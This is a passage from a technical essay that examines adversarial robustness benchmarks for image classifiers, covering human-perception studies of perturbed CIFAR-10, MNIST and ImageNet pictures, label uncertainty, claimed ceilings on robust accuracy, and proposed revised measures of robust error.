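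Addepalli and colleagues attribute a loss of ordinary accuracy to this conflict. When they doubled the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255, one standard method's ordinary accuracy fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. Some of that loss might have occurred even if every label had stayed correct, because larger changes are harder to resist.

Whether 8/255 is a safe limit depends partly on the network under attack. The changes that fool an ordinary network usually look like faint noise. A network that has learned to ignore such noise is harder to fool, and the changes that succeed tend to alter features that people also use. In CIFAR-10 pictures from *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), boats that a robust network misclassified as cars had gained wheel-like parts.

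People sometimes see the new class as well. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing two attacked pictures to an audience at EPFL, a Swiss university. The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and no colour value had changed by more than 8/255, the standard limit. Most of the audience agreed with the classifier that an altered house was a road and that an altered sea was a mountain. However, Fort had helped design the classifier and gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from. The two pictures are evidence that such changes exist within the standard limit, but they can't show how common those changes are.

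### Checking the failures of the best CIFAR-10 network

Bartoldson and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how common such changes are. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas to the results. When they extended one formula to unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data, the predicted robust accuracy levelled off at about 90%. To find out why, they examined the pictures that their best network misclassified under attack.

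That network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images, did the same. The three people also labelled the original pictures.

Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network had got right. This gave 90.46%, close to the formula's prediction, and implies that the average person correctly labelled about 64% of the other 2,629 pictures.

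They then classed each picture as valid or invalid. A picture was valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the recorded label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones. Invalid pictures account for $727/2629$, or about 28%, of the network's failures, and for 7.3% of the test set. The larger estimate of about a tenth is the average person's error rate, which includes mistakes on valid pictures.

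| | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 left after removing invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's and people's scores by about 6 points each, so the gap between them barely changes. The benchmark therefore makes both look worse than they are, by about the same amount. Nearly three-quarters of the failures remain, on pictures that at least some labellers could still recognise.

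The invalid pictures fall into two groups. In 39% of them, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, both might have said "dog" for a picture that began as a horse. The network answered as most people did, but its answers still counted towards robust error. In the rest, the labellers could see no clear object. These pictures are not over-invariance traps in the strict sense used for the digits, because people have no new label for a classifier to match. But a classifier that must choose one of ten classes can get them right only by luck or by using details that people can't see.

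### How far to trust the count of 727

The three labellers all worked on the project and knew that the network had misclassified every attacked picture they were shown. Their web page showed the original after each attacked picture, so they could learn how attacks usually disguise a horse, for example. This would have helped them recover the recorded labels and so lowered the count of invalid pictures. The rule for validity was also lenient, because one confident person could make a picture valid even if the other two and GPT-4 all saw something else. More pictures would have been invalid if the rule had required most people to give the recorded label.

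Other features of the study could have raised the count. GPT-4 gave the recorded label for only 44% of the attacked pictures, so it was a weak fourth labeller. The people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, and some of the 727 pictures may have been hard to recognise before the attack. A larger panel of outsiders could give a much higher or lower figure. Such a study could follow *SCOOTER* (2025), which sets out a protocol for online studies of how people see altered images, with enough participants for statistical tests.

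The study also checked only the network's failures. If the network kept the recorded label on a picture that people would have relabelled, that picture is among the 7,371 successes. The MNIST study found over-invariant errors among pictures counted as successes. The count of 727 therefore gives an idea of how many failures are unfair but leaves out any undeserved successes.

The attacks searched for changes that would fool the network, and people saw only the results, so the 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool them. An attacker who could search for changes that fool people might find many more of them within the same limit.

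### What small changes do to human viewers

Nobody can compute which pixel changes would mislead a human brain, so researchers make changes that fool networks and test whether the same changes affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), the changes had to fool ten ordinary networks at once, and each colour value could move by up to 32 levels out of 255. The networks' inputs were blurred to imitate the eye. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

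People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on unaltered ones. Extra noise alone can't explain this, because they did better when the researchers turned the same pattern upside down before adding it. In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong labels. When shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example, they chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance. But with unlimited time, people generally recognised the original class, and Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their changes had fooled hurried viewers without altering the true class.

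A later study by some of the same researchers, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Even changes of 2 levels had a measurable effect. In one experiment, people's choices followed those changes 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make them.

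This gives some support to the standard limits. When people named single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels, so the changes had influenced their judgement without changing the label. At 32 levels, this is less clear. In an untimed test with 50 people, the error rate for telling cats from dogs was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on the upside-down controls.

Both studies mostly used ordinary networks to make the changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They showed 119 people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes made with an ordinary network had very little effect. With an adversarially trained network, changes of $\ell_2$ size 30 led people to choose a wrong class about 90% of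 the time. When the changes targeted a particular wrong class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Results were similar for viewing times between a tenth and eight-tenths of a second.

These changes were larger than the ones on the leaderboards. If an attacker moves every colour value in one of these photographs by the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 6, a fifth of the size used here. We therefore can't use the 90% figure to estimate how often label-changing perturbations occur in the standard ImageNet test. But random noise of size 30 hardly affects people's ability to recognise a picture, and two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. A researcher who tested a limit of 30 with random noise would have judged it safe, but an attacker with a robust network could have stayed within that limit and changed what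 most people saw.

Experiments in which people must pick from a list call for some caution. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial pictures was weak and depended on which pictures and answers the experimenters offered. When they controlled for these choices, agreement fell almost to chance. This objection applies to the 60% figure from Gaziv and colleagues, since a viewer with nine options may choose the least bad one. It applies less to the 90% figure, because the original class was always on the list and people rejected it.

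Taken with the CIFAR-10 study, these experiments suggest that the standard test becomes less fair as networks improve. Attacks on a weak network mostly produce noise that people ignore, so the test is right to count the resulting failures as errors, but attacks on a strong network more often produce pictures that people would relabel too.

### When people are fooled and when the label has changed

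Elsayed and colleagues treat an unhurried viewer's judgement as the truth when deciding whether their changes fooled viewers or altered a picture's true class. This works only if the changes don't affect unhurried viewers. If those viewers also see a dog in an altered picture of a horse, somebody has to decide whether the label describes the original animal or the altered picture.

Suppose a ranger uses a wildlife camera to count horses, and someone tampers with the files. The ranger wants the answer "horse" because a horse walked past the camera. If the correct label depends on what was in front of the camera, the altered picture fools people as well as the network, and robust error should be measured against the recorded label. A network might be able to meet this demand, since networks can use details in CIFAR-10 pictures that people miss, and the altered pixels might still reveal the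 horse.

If a website instead wants to sort pictures as its visitors would, "dog" is the better answer and the recorded label is out of date. Handwritten digits are more like this second case. If someone adds strokes to a 3 until everyone reads it as a 5, there is no photographed object, such as an animal, that makes "3" the right answer.

Even the ranger can't always insist on the recorded label. If an allowed change to a photograph of a real dog could produce the same altered picture, no classifier can be right for both original photographs, because it gives the altered picture only one label. Whether this happens depends on how close together the two classes are, and human judgements alone aren't enough to tell.

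### Pictures that the perturbation set leaves out

Robust error also does not measure how a classifier handles pictures outside the perturbation sets, including many that people can label easily. Two classifiers with the same robust error may behave quite differently on these pictures.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack by making large, visible changes that do not alter the network's prediction. The attack turned CIFAR-10 objects into coloured noise, but the network kept its original prediction on every picture with almost complete confidence. The largest changes had an $\ell_2$ size of about 16, roughly nine times the maximum under the 8/255 limit. A second network, not used in the attack, recognised only 48.5% of the pictures. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The direct evidence about people is limited because Borji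 tested only five and otherwise used networks as substitutes.

Adversarial training seems to bring networks somewhat closer to people in other respects. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people classified pictures that a network treats as equivalent, and found a robust network's pictures easier to recognise than an ordinary network's. But some of what the robust network ignored was peculiar to that network.

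Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this partial agreement more severely in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet networks and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator, so the pictures contained object-like shapes and not just noise. They generated three pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total.

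Ten of the sixty participants judged each picture, with unlimited time to choose between the two networks' answers. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the judgements about pictures aimed at it, no better than chance. Each person's answer matched the majority of the other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not just guessing. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten viewers agreed.

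Those near-chance scores are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, and people had to choose one of the two, so every judgement agreed with exactly one network and the average across the four networks had to be 50%. One network could have done much better than the others, and Reznik and colleagues calculate that a network that matched people's judgements would have scored about 86%. The scores are evidence that none of the four came close to that, but we can't infer anything about robust networks in general from the average.

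The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks on RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The design did not force this 14-point gap, but the pictures were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

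Reznik and colleagues stress that none of this counts as a failure of robustness in the technical sense, because their pictures were not restricted to the small neighbourhoods of photographs that robust error covers. But the results do bear on what we can expect from a better score. Among the 17 networks, agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, and robust accuracy did not reliably predict which networks agreed more. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results give no sign that higher robust accuracy brings a network's categories closer to ours.

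## How taking the worst case magnifies label uncertainty

A classifier can be marked wrong because people disagree about an input, or because an attacker moves the input to where people would label it differently. Robust error includes both kinds of error, so it can be far larger than the error from disagreement alone. In the line example, the best classifier has an ordinary error of 5% and a robust error of 20%.

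### From 5% to 20% on the line

Suppose the share of people who say "cat" rises steadily from 0 at 4 to 1 at 6, and the best classifier says "cat" above 5. At 4.5, where a quarter of people say "cat", the classifier answers "not cat". Without an attacker, it is wrong only if the recorded label comes from that quarter. Now suppose an attacker can move the input by up to 1. If the recorded label is "not cat", the attacker moves the input to 5.1 and the classifier answers "cat". If the recorded label is "cat", the classifier was already wrong, so the input counts as an error whichever label was recorded.

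Every input between 4 and 6 is within 1 of the classifier's boundary, so all of them fail. Inputs below 4 or above 6 are safe, because people agree about them and the attacker can't push them across the boundary. A fifth of all inputs therefore fail. The attacker raises the failure rate of contested inputs from 25% to 100%. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because the strip of failing inputs moves with it. The flawed classifier, which says "cat" only above 7, has a robust error of 30%.

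Recording the majority's answer instead of one person's lowers the best classifier's ordinary error to zero, but its robust error is still 20%. The input at 4.5 now always has the label "not cat", and the attacker can still move it to 5.1.

A weaker attacker does less damage. If the limit is $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary always fail, and the other contested inputs fail only when the recorded label is the minority's. With one random person's answer as the label, the best classifier's robust error is

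$$\frac{1}{10}\left[2\varepsilon+\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{2}\right]=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{20}.$$

The last column of the table below uses a stricter rule, under which an input counts as lost if people disagree about any input the attacker can reach from it.

| Attacker's limit | One random person's label | Majority label | Every neighbour's label must be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 20% |
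| 0.5 | 11.25% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

With a limit of 1, the strict rule rejects every input between 3 and 7. For example, it rejects an input at 3.5, even though nobody calls that input a cat and the best classifier answers "not cat" everywhere up to 4.5.

The extra error comes from inputs close to a border between classes, so it can occur even when people agree on every label. If everybody agreed on a sharp boundary at 5, the scores would be the same as with majority labels. Disagreement matters because it is a sign that a dataset contains inputs close to a border.

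### Robustness as fitting a blurred distribution

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that label uncertainty helps explain why certified accuracy has risen slowly. They report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

Zhang and Sun start from the requirement that each input share its label with every neighbour inside the limit. A neighbour of several inputs may therefore receive conflicting labels. If every input spreads its label evenly over its neighbourhood, the result is a blurred version of the original distribution (mathematically, a convolution). Their first theorem is that training for certified robustness fits a classifier to this blurred distribution rather than the original one.

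Their second theorem states that blurring can't lower the Bayes error. Write $p_k(x)$ for how densely class $k$ occupies the point $x$, and $v$ for the even spread over a neighbourhood. The proof rests on the inequality

$$\max_k\int p_k(x-x')\,v(x')\,dx'\;\le\;\int\max_k p_k(x-x')\,v(x')\,dx'.$$

The classifier on the left must give a single answer for all the inputs that blurring has mixed together at $x$. Letting it choose the best answer for each input separately, as on the right, cannot make it do worse.

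On the line with a limit of 1, blurring widens the contested zone from 4–6 to 3–7 and raises the Bayes error from 5% to about 6.7%. Zhang and Sun measured the same effect on two artificial datasets with a limit of 0.15. The Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, two interlocking crescents of points, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, a more irregular dataset.

But 6.7% is much less than the robust error of 20%, so fitting the blurred distribution can't be the same task as minimising robust error. The blurred distribution describes changes drawn at random, so a classifier's error on it is an average over those changes. Robust error counts an example as wrong if the classifier is wrong about any of the changes. Zhang and Sun's proof of the first theorem starts from this all-or-nothing rule but then invalidly treats it as an average. Their second theorem still holds and is useful. Worst-case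 error is never lower than average error, so the blurred distribution's Bayes error is a valid lower limit on robust error, though often a loose one.

### Whether one dissenter should make an input count as lost

Zhang and Sun's third theorem gives a much higher floor. They define robustness so that a classifier's answer must match every label that could occur at an input or at any of its neighbours. If an input could carry either of two labels, any answer contradicts one of them. The lowest possible error under this definition is therefore at least the share of inputs with any uncertainty at all:

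$$\int\Big\lceil 1-\max_k p(k\mid x)\Big\rceil\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The brackets round every number above zero up to 1, so an input with 1% dissent counts as much as one with an even split. On the line, this gives a floor of 20% even if the attacker can't move anything, compared with a Bayes error of 5%. With two classes, the floor is always at least twice the Bayes error, because a minority can't be larger than half.

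Applying this rule to people's votes gives absurd results. In CIFAR-10H, at least one person dissented on 64.4% of the test pictures. If all of those count as errors, no classifier can score above 35.6%, even without an attacker. Yet an ordinary undefended network matches the recorded label on 94.78% of the pictures.

The ceiling would also depend on how many people labeled each picture. With 500 people, occasional mistakes would leave almost no picture with a unanimous vote, even if every picture were clear, so the ceiling would fall to nearly zero.

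Zhang and Sun's own experiments have a similar problem. When they also checked a classifier's answers against the true labels of sampled neighbours, certified accuracy on Moons fell from 84.24% to less than 0.00001%. The two crescents overlap, so a large enough sample around almost any point will include a neighbour with the other label. On CIFAR-10 the drop was smaller, from 60.12% to 54.26%. Zhang and Sun take these drops as a sign that the robustness requirement itself may need rethinking.

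One dissenter shouldn't be enough to count an input as lost. Weighting each input by its share of dissenters would avoid this, and so would setting a cut-off for that share. For example, if only the 886 CIFAR-10 pictures with seriously divided votes counted as lost, the ceiling on accuracy would be about 91%.

### The 67.49% ceiling for CIFAR-10

For their main result, Zhang and Sun use a less strict formula that doesn't require neighbours' labels to be certain. It counts every input within reach of the blurred distribution's best boundary as a failure. For all other inputs, it adds the minority share of the blurred labels. On CIFAR-10 the total is 32.51%, so they conclude that no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 67.49%.

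Even when the distribution is known exactly, this formula can overstate the unavoidable error. On the line it gives 20.8%, of which 20% comes from the inputs between 4 and 6 and 0.8% from the inputs just outside, where blurring has created disagreement. The best classifier's robust error is 20%, which is below the supposed minimum.

The exact distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a small mound of probability around each known picture and adds the mounds together. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and each class has only 5,000 training pictures, so nearly all of the space between the pictures is empty. The width chosen for the mounds therefore strongly affects how much two classes appear to overlap, and the ceiling depends on that overlap. Ushio and colleagues cite avoiding this problem as an advantage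 of estimating Bayes error from votes.

Estimates from votes can also vary widely. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (August 2026) compares several ways of estimating the best possible score on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by emotion. One measure of how close a classifier had come to that score ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator. A value of 1 would mean that no improvement was possible. The paper concerns ordinary error, but a ceiling on robust accuracy needs the same kind of estimate and must also account for an attacker.

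The 67.49% figure is for a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Several networks have scored higher at that limit or a larger one. Melis and colleagues measured 72.41% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 71.47% to 76.14% for four fast training methods. These scores are all upper estimates. A proof would be stronger evidence, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) nearly provide one in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*.

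Their classifier relies on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. The vote can change only gradually as the picture changes, so a clear enough majority guarantees, with high confidence, the same answer within a certain $\ell_2$ distance. At a distance of 0.5, certified accuracy was 70.7%. Zhang and Sun's limit lets an attacker change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 2/255, which moves the picture by at most $\tfrac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx0.43$, so the guarantee at 0.5 covers every change they allow.

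| Network | Limit | Evidence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, trained for proof | 2/255 | Proof | 65.08% |
| Melis and colleagues, adversarially trained | 2/255 | Attack | 72.41% |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, best method | 2/255 | Attack | 76.14% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | Attack | 73.71% |
| Chen and colleagues | $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 | Proof with high confidence | 70.7% |

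The ceiling is almost certainly too low. The proof alone doesn't settle the matter, because Chen and colleagues tested only 512 pictures and a lead of three points is within sampling error. But for the ceiling to hold, the attacks would also have to have missed many weaknesses. The highest score at 2/255 would have to be almost nine points too high. Bartoldson and colleagues' network would have to be overrated by six points at four times that limit, since a smaller limit can only raise its score. By comparison, AutoAttack's figure of 68.39% for the network that Melis and colleagues trained to be provably robust was at most 3.3 points above the true value.

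The limits of current proof methods could also explain the slow rise in certified accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that training networks to be easier to verify still reduces their accuracy considerably. A certified score of 65%, close to a ceiling of 67%, may therefore reflect only those limits and not ambiguous labels.

### Label uncertainty among a network's errors

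In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) measure how much people disagree about a picture's label, not only whether they disagree. Their label uncertainty score for a picture is 1 minus the share of people who chose the recorded label, plus the largest share for any other label. If the recorded label is "cat" and the votes are 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% deer, the score is $1-0.6+0.3=0.7$. A unanimous vote for the recorded label gives 0, an even split between the recorded label and one other gives 1, and a unanimous vote for a different label gives 2.

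In the CIFAR-10H votes, more than 80% of the test pictures have a label uncertainty below 0.1, about 2% are above 0.7, and the average is below 0.1. Among the pictures that leading robust networks misclassified, the average was between 0.17 and 0.23, so these networks do err more often on pictures that people find uncertain. But a picture would score 0.17 if only four or five out of 51 people chose the same wrong class, so most of the errors can't be on pictures that divide people evenly.

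Zhang and Evans then used this pattern to derive a limit on robust accuracy. If a classifier is wrong about some region of inputs, an attacker can exploit any input close enough to be moved into that region. They therefore searched for the region of a given size that has the fewest other inputs within reach. For a classifier with an ordinary error of at least 8%, a search that ignored labels gave a limit of about 90% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. When they allowed only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, similar to that of real networks' errors, the limit fell to about 82%.

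The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, which was 24 points below the older limit. Taking labels into account explained about 8 of those points. Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain inputs may be a more fundamental cause of the networks' weakness than geometry alone, but the other 16 points remained unexplained. Bartoldson and colleagues have since closed about half of that 16-point gap with a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

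The 82% limit is also not proven. The search is a heuristic, and a better one might find a region that exposes fewer inputs, which would raise the limit. The 0.17 requirement is based on the errors of existing networks, and future networks may make different errors.

To test how much the uncertain pictures matter, Zhang and Evans ran a simpler experiment in which an adversarially trained network could abstain on the 2% of test pictures with the highest label uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all the test pictures to 60.4% on those that remained. If the network had failed on every picture removed, its robust accuracy would have risen to 60.7%, the maximum possible gain of 1.2 points. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%.

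We can work out from these percentages roughly how often the network failed on each group of pictures.

| | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 most uncertain pictures | About 40% | About 85% |
| Other 9,800 pictures | 9.7% | 39.6% |

The worst case does produce a high error rate on uncertain pictures, as it does on the line. Under attack, the network fails on about 170 of the 200 uncertain pictures, but these make up only about 4% of its roughly 4,050 failures. The rest are on pictures with less disagreement, most of which have hardly any. Zhang and Evans call abstention a promising path to robustness, but their result suggests that on CIFAR-10 it can remove only a small part of the error unless the network also abstains on many clear pictures.

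### Why separated photographs don't settle the question

The main reply to all these limits is that real photographs don't cluster near the border between classes as the inputs on the line do. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart pictures from different classes are in four datasets, using the $\ell_\infty$ distance with colour values from 0 to 1.

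| Dataset | Usual limit | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these distances leave out a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. Test pictures were at least that far from the training pictures of other classes. On CIFAR-10, 0.212 is about 54 of the 255 brightness levels, but changing two pictures by 8 levels each can close a gap of only 16.

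Yang and colleagues prove that if an attacker can move an input by at most $r$, a perfect robust classifier exists whenever different classes are more than $2r$ apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker alters a cat picture, the result is still within $r$ of the original. Every dog picture is more than $2r$ from the original, so it is more than $r$ from the altered picture, and the classifier still answers "cat".

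This is a strong argument against the claim that robust error on the standard test sets must stay high, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the perfect classifier. Ten inputs on the line, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, show why. With majority labels, the closest two inputs from different classes are 1 apart, at 4.5 and 5.5, so if the attacker's limit is 0.4, a classifier can have no robust error on these ten inputs. Yet a quarter of people disagree with the label at 4.5, and the attacker can move that input to 4.9, where 45% do. On the whole line, the best possible robust error at this limit is 8%, because the line includes inputs between 4.5 and 5.5.

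MNIST shows that the distance between two digits is a poor guide to how people will read the pictures in between. Its classes are more than 0.7 apart, so by the theorem, a perfect robust classifier exists for the training digits at a limit of 0.3. Yet most viewers relabeled more than a fifth of the test digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that limit.

The choice of distance also makes separation easy to achieve, because the $\ell_\infty$ distance depends only on the colour value that differs most. Two photographs can look alike overall and still be 54 levels apart because a single pixel is bright in one and dark in the other.

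Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separated samples don't prove that the underlying distributions are separated, and that dogs that look like cats may exist but are mostly missing from these clean datasets. They expect such pictures to be too rare to affect test scores much. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone who uses a classifier on unfiltered photographs can't assume the same.

In reply to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun argue that taking and compressing a photograph loses information. As evidence, they note that the CIFAR-10H votes were not unanimous on more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. But networks can use details in the pictures that those voters missed. Ushio and colleagues cite a network that got only 0.05% of the test pictures wrong when sorting them into two groups of CIFAR-10's classes.

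Even where a perfect robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to train. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any amount of training data, there are families of tasks where ordinary accuracy is easy to learn and a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy. The training data don't contain enough information to identify the robust classifier. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks did much better on training pictures than on test pictures, which suggests a similar shortage in practice. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two training methods. Many of the failures on clear CIFAR-10 pictures may therefore come from too little data or poor training, which better methods could fix without changing the labels.

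## Revised measures that keep the worst case

On the line, the classifier that labels inputs above 5 "cat" agrees with most people at every input, yet its robust error is 20%. Better training can't remove these failures, because robust error compares the classifier's answer for the altered input with the label for the original. Several researchers have proposed measures that still let an attacker pick the worst change but redefine what counts as a mistake. The main argument against these measures is that they all need information about inputs outside the test set.

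### Judging the answer at the changed input

The most direct repair is to compare the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered input. If $c(x')$ is that label, the measure becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq c(x')]\Big].$$

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this error-region risk, because the attacker has to move the input into the region where the classifier is wrong. They distinguish it from a definition that counts any change in the classifier's answer, $f(x')\neq f(x)$, and from standard robust error, $f(x')\neq c(x)$. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original input and no allowed change alters the correct label.

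Otherwise they can differ widely, as Diochnos and colleagues show with simple rules about strings of bits. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when the first three bits are all 1 and "no" otherwise, and an attacker may flip one bit. If a classifier has learned exactly this rule, the attacker can change its answer when the first three bits are 111, 110, 101 or 011, which covers half of all random strings. The classifier's error is therefore 50% under the other two definitions, but its error-region risk is zero because every flip that changes its answer also changes the correct answer.

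A perfect classifier has zero error-region risk, but a nearly perfect one can still have a high risk. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong about 1% of random strings of $n$ bits, an attacker can raise its error-region risk to 50% by changing about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits, or 117 out of 10,000. These figures don't carry over to image classifiers, because photographs are nothing like random bits.

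Where people disagree, the majority's answer can serve as $c(x')$. On the line, this lowers the best classifier's error from 20% to zero and raises the flawed classifier's from 30% to 40%. The flawed classifier contradicts the majority between 5 and 7, and an attacker can move any input between 4 and 8 into that range. When an input moves from 4.6 to 5.6, the flawed classifier's answer is correct under standard robust error but wrong under the revised measure. The revised measure therefore removes unfair errors and also detects over-invariant ones.

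### Leaving out changes that alter the label

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) changes the perturbation set instead. It uses a reference classifier $g$ and considers only the changes that leave $g$'s label the same. As a share of failing inputs, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x),\;g(x')=g(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq g(x)]\Big].$$

If $g$ is the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, it also has no failures under this measure, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle.

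That conclusion partly follows from the definition, because every reference classifier has zero error against itself. If the flawed classifier on the line were the reference, it would have an error of zero and the best classifier would have an error of 30%. The result therefore depends on whether $g$ is the right reference. For pictures, the natural choice is people.

With the majority as the reference, the best classifier's error is zero and the flawed classifier's is 30%. The flawed classifier's error is lower than its error-region risk because moving an input from 4.6 to 5.6 no longer counts. This measure removes unfair failures, but it can't detect a classifier that ignores a real change of class. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, the provably robust network mislabelled most of the altered digits that viewers relabelled, and this measure would leave those digits out.

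*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) follows the same principle. It calls a change adversarial only if the true label stays the same and the altered input still belongs to the task. If the classifier already gets the original input wrong, the error counts as a failure without any change.

### A limit that depends on the input

Another way to avoid changes that alter the label is to make the limit smaller near a border between classes. If all inputs share one limit, a small increase in it can favor a very different classifier. On the line with a limit of 2.4, the best classifier has a robust error of 48%, compared with 50% for a classifier that never predicts "cat". If the limit rises to 2.6, the best classifier's robust error becomes 52%, so the one that never predicts "cat" has the lower robust error, even though the two label half the inputs differently.

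Chowdhury and Urner prove in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) that this can happen even when every label is certain and the classes are separated by a gap. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally common and 1 apart, and everybody calls one a cat and the other not a cat. If the limit is below 0.5, a classifier with its boundary halfway between them has no robust error. If the limit is just above 0.5, the two perturbation sets overlap, so every classifier must fail on at least one input. The lowest possible robust error jumps to 50%, and a classifier that labels both inputs "not a cat" achieves it.

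At that point an accurate classifier can still tie by moving its boundary towards one of the inputs. Once the limit exceeds 1, the attacker can turn either input into the other, so every accurate classifier fails on both. Only a classifier that gives both inputs the same answer can keep its robust error to 50%. The classifier with the lowest robust error must therefore disagree with the most accurate one on one of the two inputs.

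Near-even votes can produce the same result with a much smaller limit. Chowdhury and Urner describe inputs that fill two separate rectangles, each 2 units high. Suppose 51% of people label inputs in the upper half of each rectangle "cat", and 49% do so in the lower half. The most accurate classifier says "cat" only in the upper halves and has an ordinary error of 49%. With a limit of 0.1, a tenth of the inputs are so close to its boundary that they always count as errors, which raises its robust error to about 54%. A classifier that gives a single answer throughout each rectangle has a robust error of 50%, although it contradicts the majority on half the inputs.

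Their remedy is to require a classifier to be as stable at each input as the most accurate classifier is. Let $b$ be the most accurate classifier, and let $B^f(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ in which $f$ gives only one answer. The input counts as a failure if

$$f(x)\neq y\quad\text{or}\quad B^{b}(x)\not\subseteq B^{f}(x).$$

On the line, the best classifier gives the same answer within a distance of 4 from an input at 9, but only within 0.5 from an input at 5.5. The rule requires any other classifier to keep its answer at least as far from each input. With majority labels, the best classifier has no failures, and the flawed one fails on every input above 5, which is 50% of inputs.

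This rule is too strict. A classifier that says "cat" above 5.01 also scores 50%, because it fails to keep its answer all the way down to 5, even though it is almost identical to the best one. The rule also ignores how far an attacker can move an input. An attacker would have to move an input at 9 by almost 4 to make this classifier give a wrong answer.

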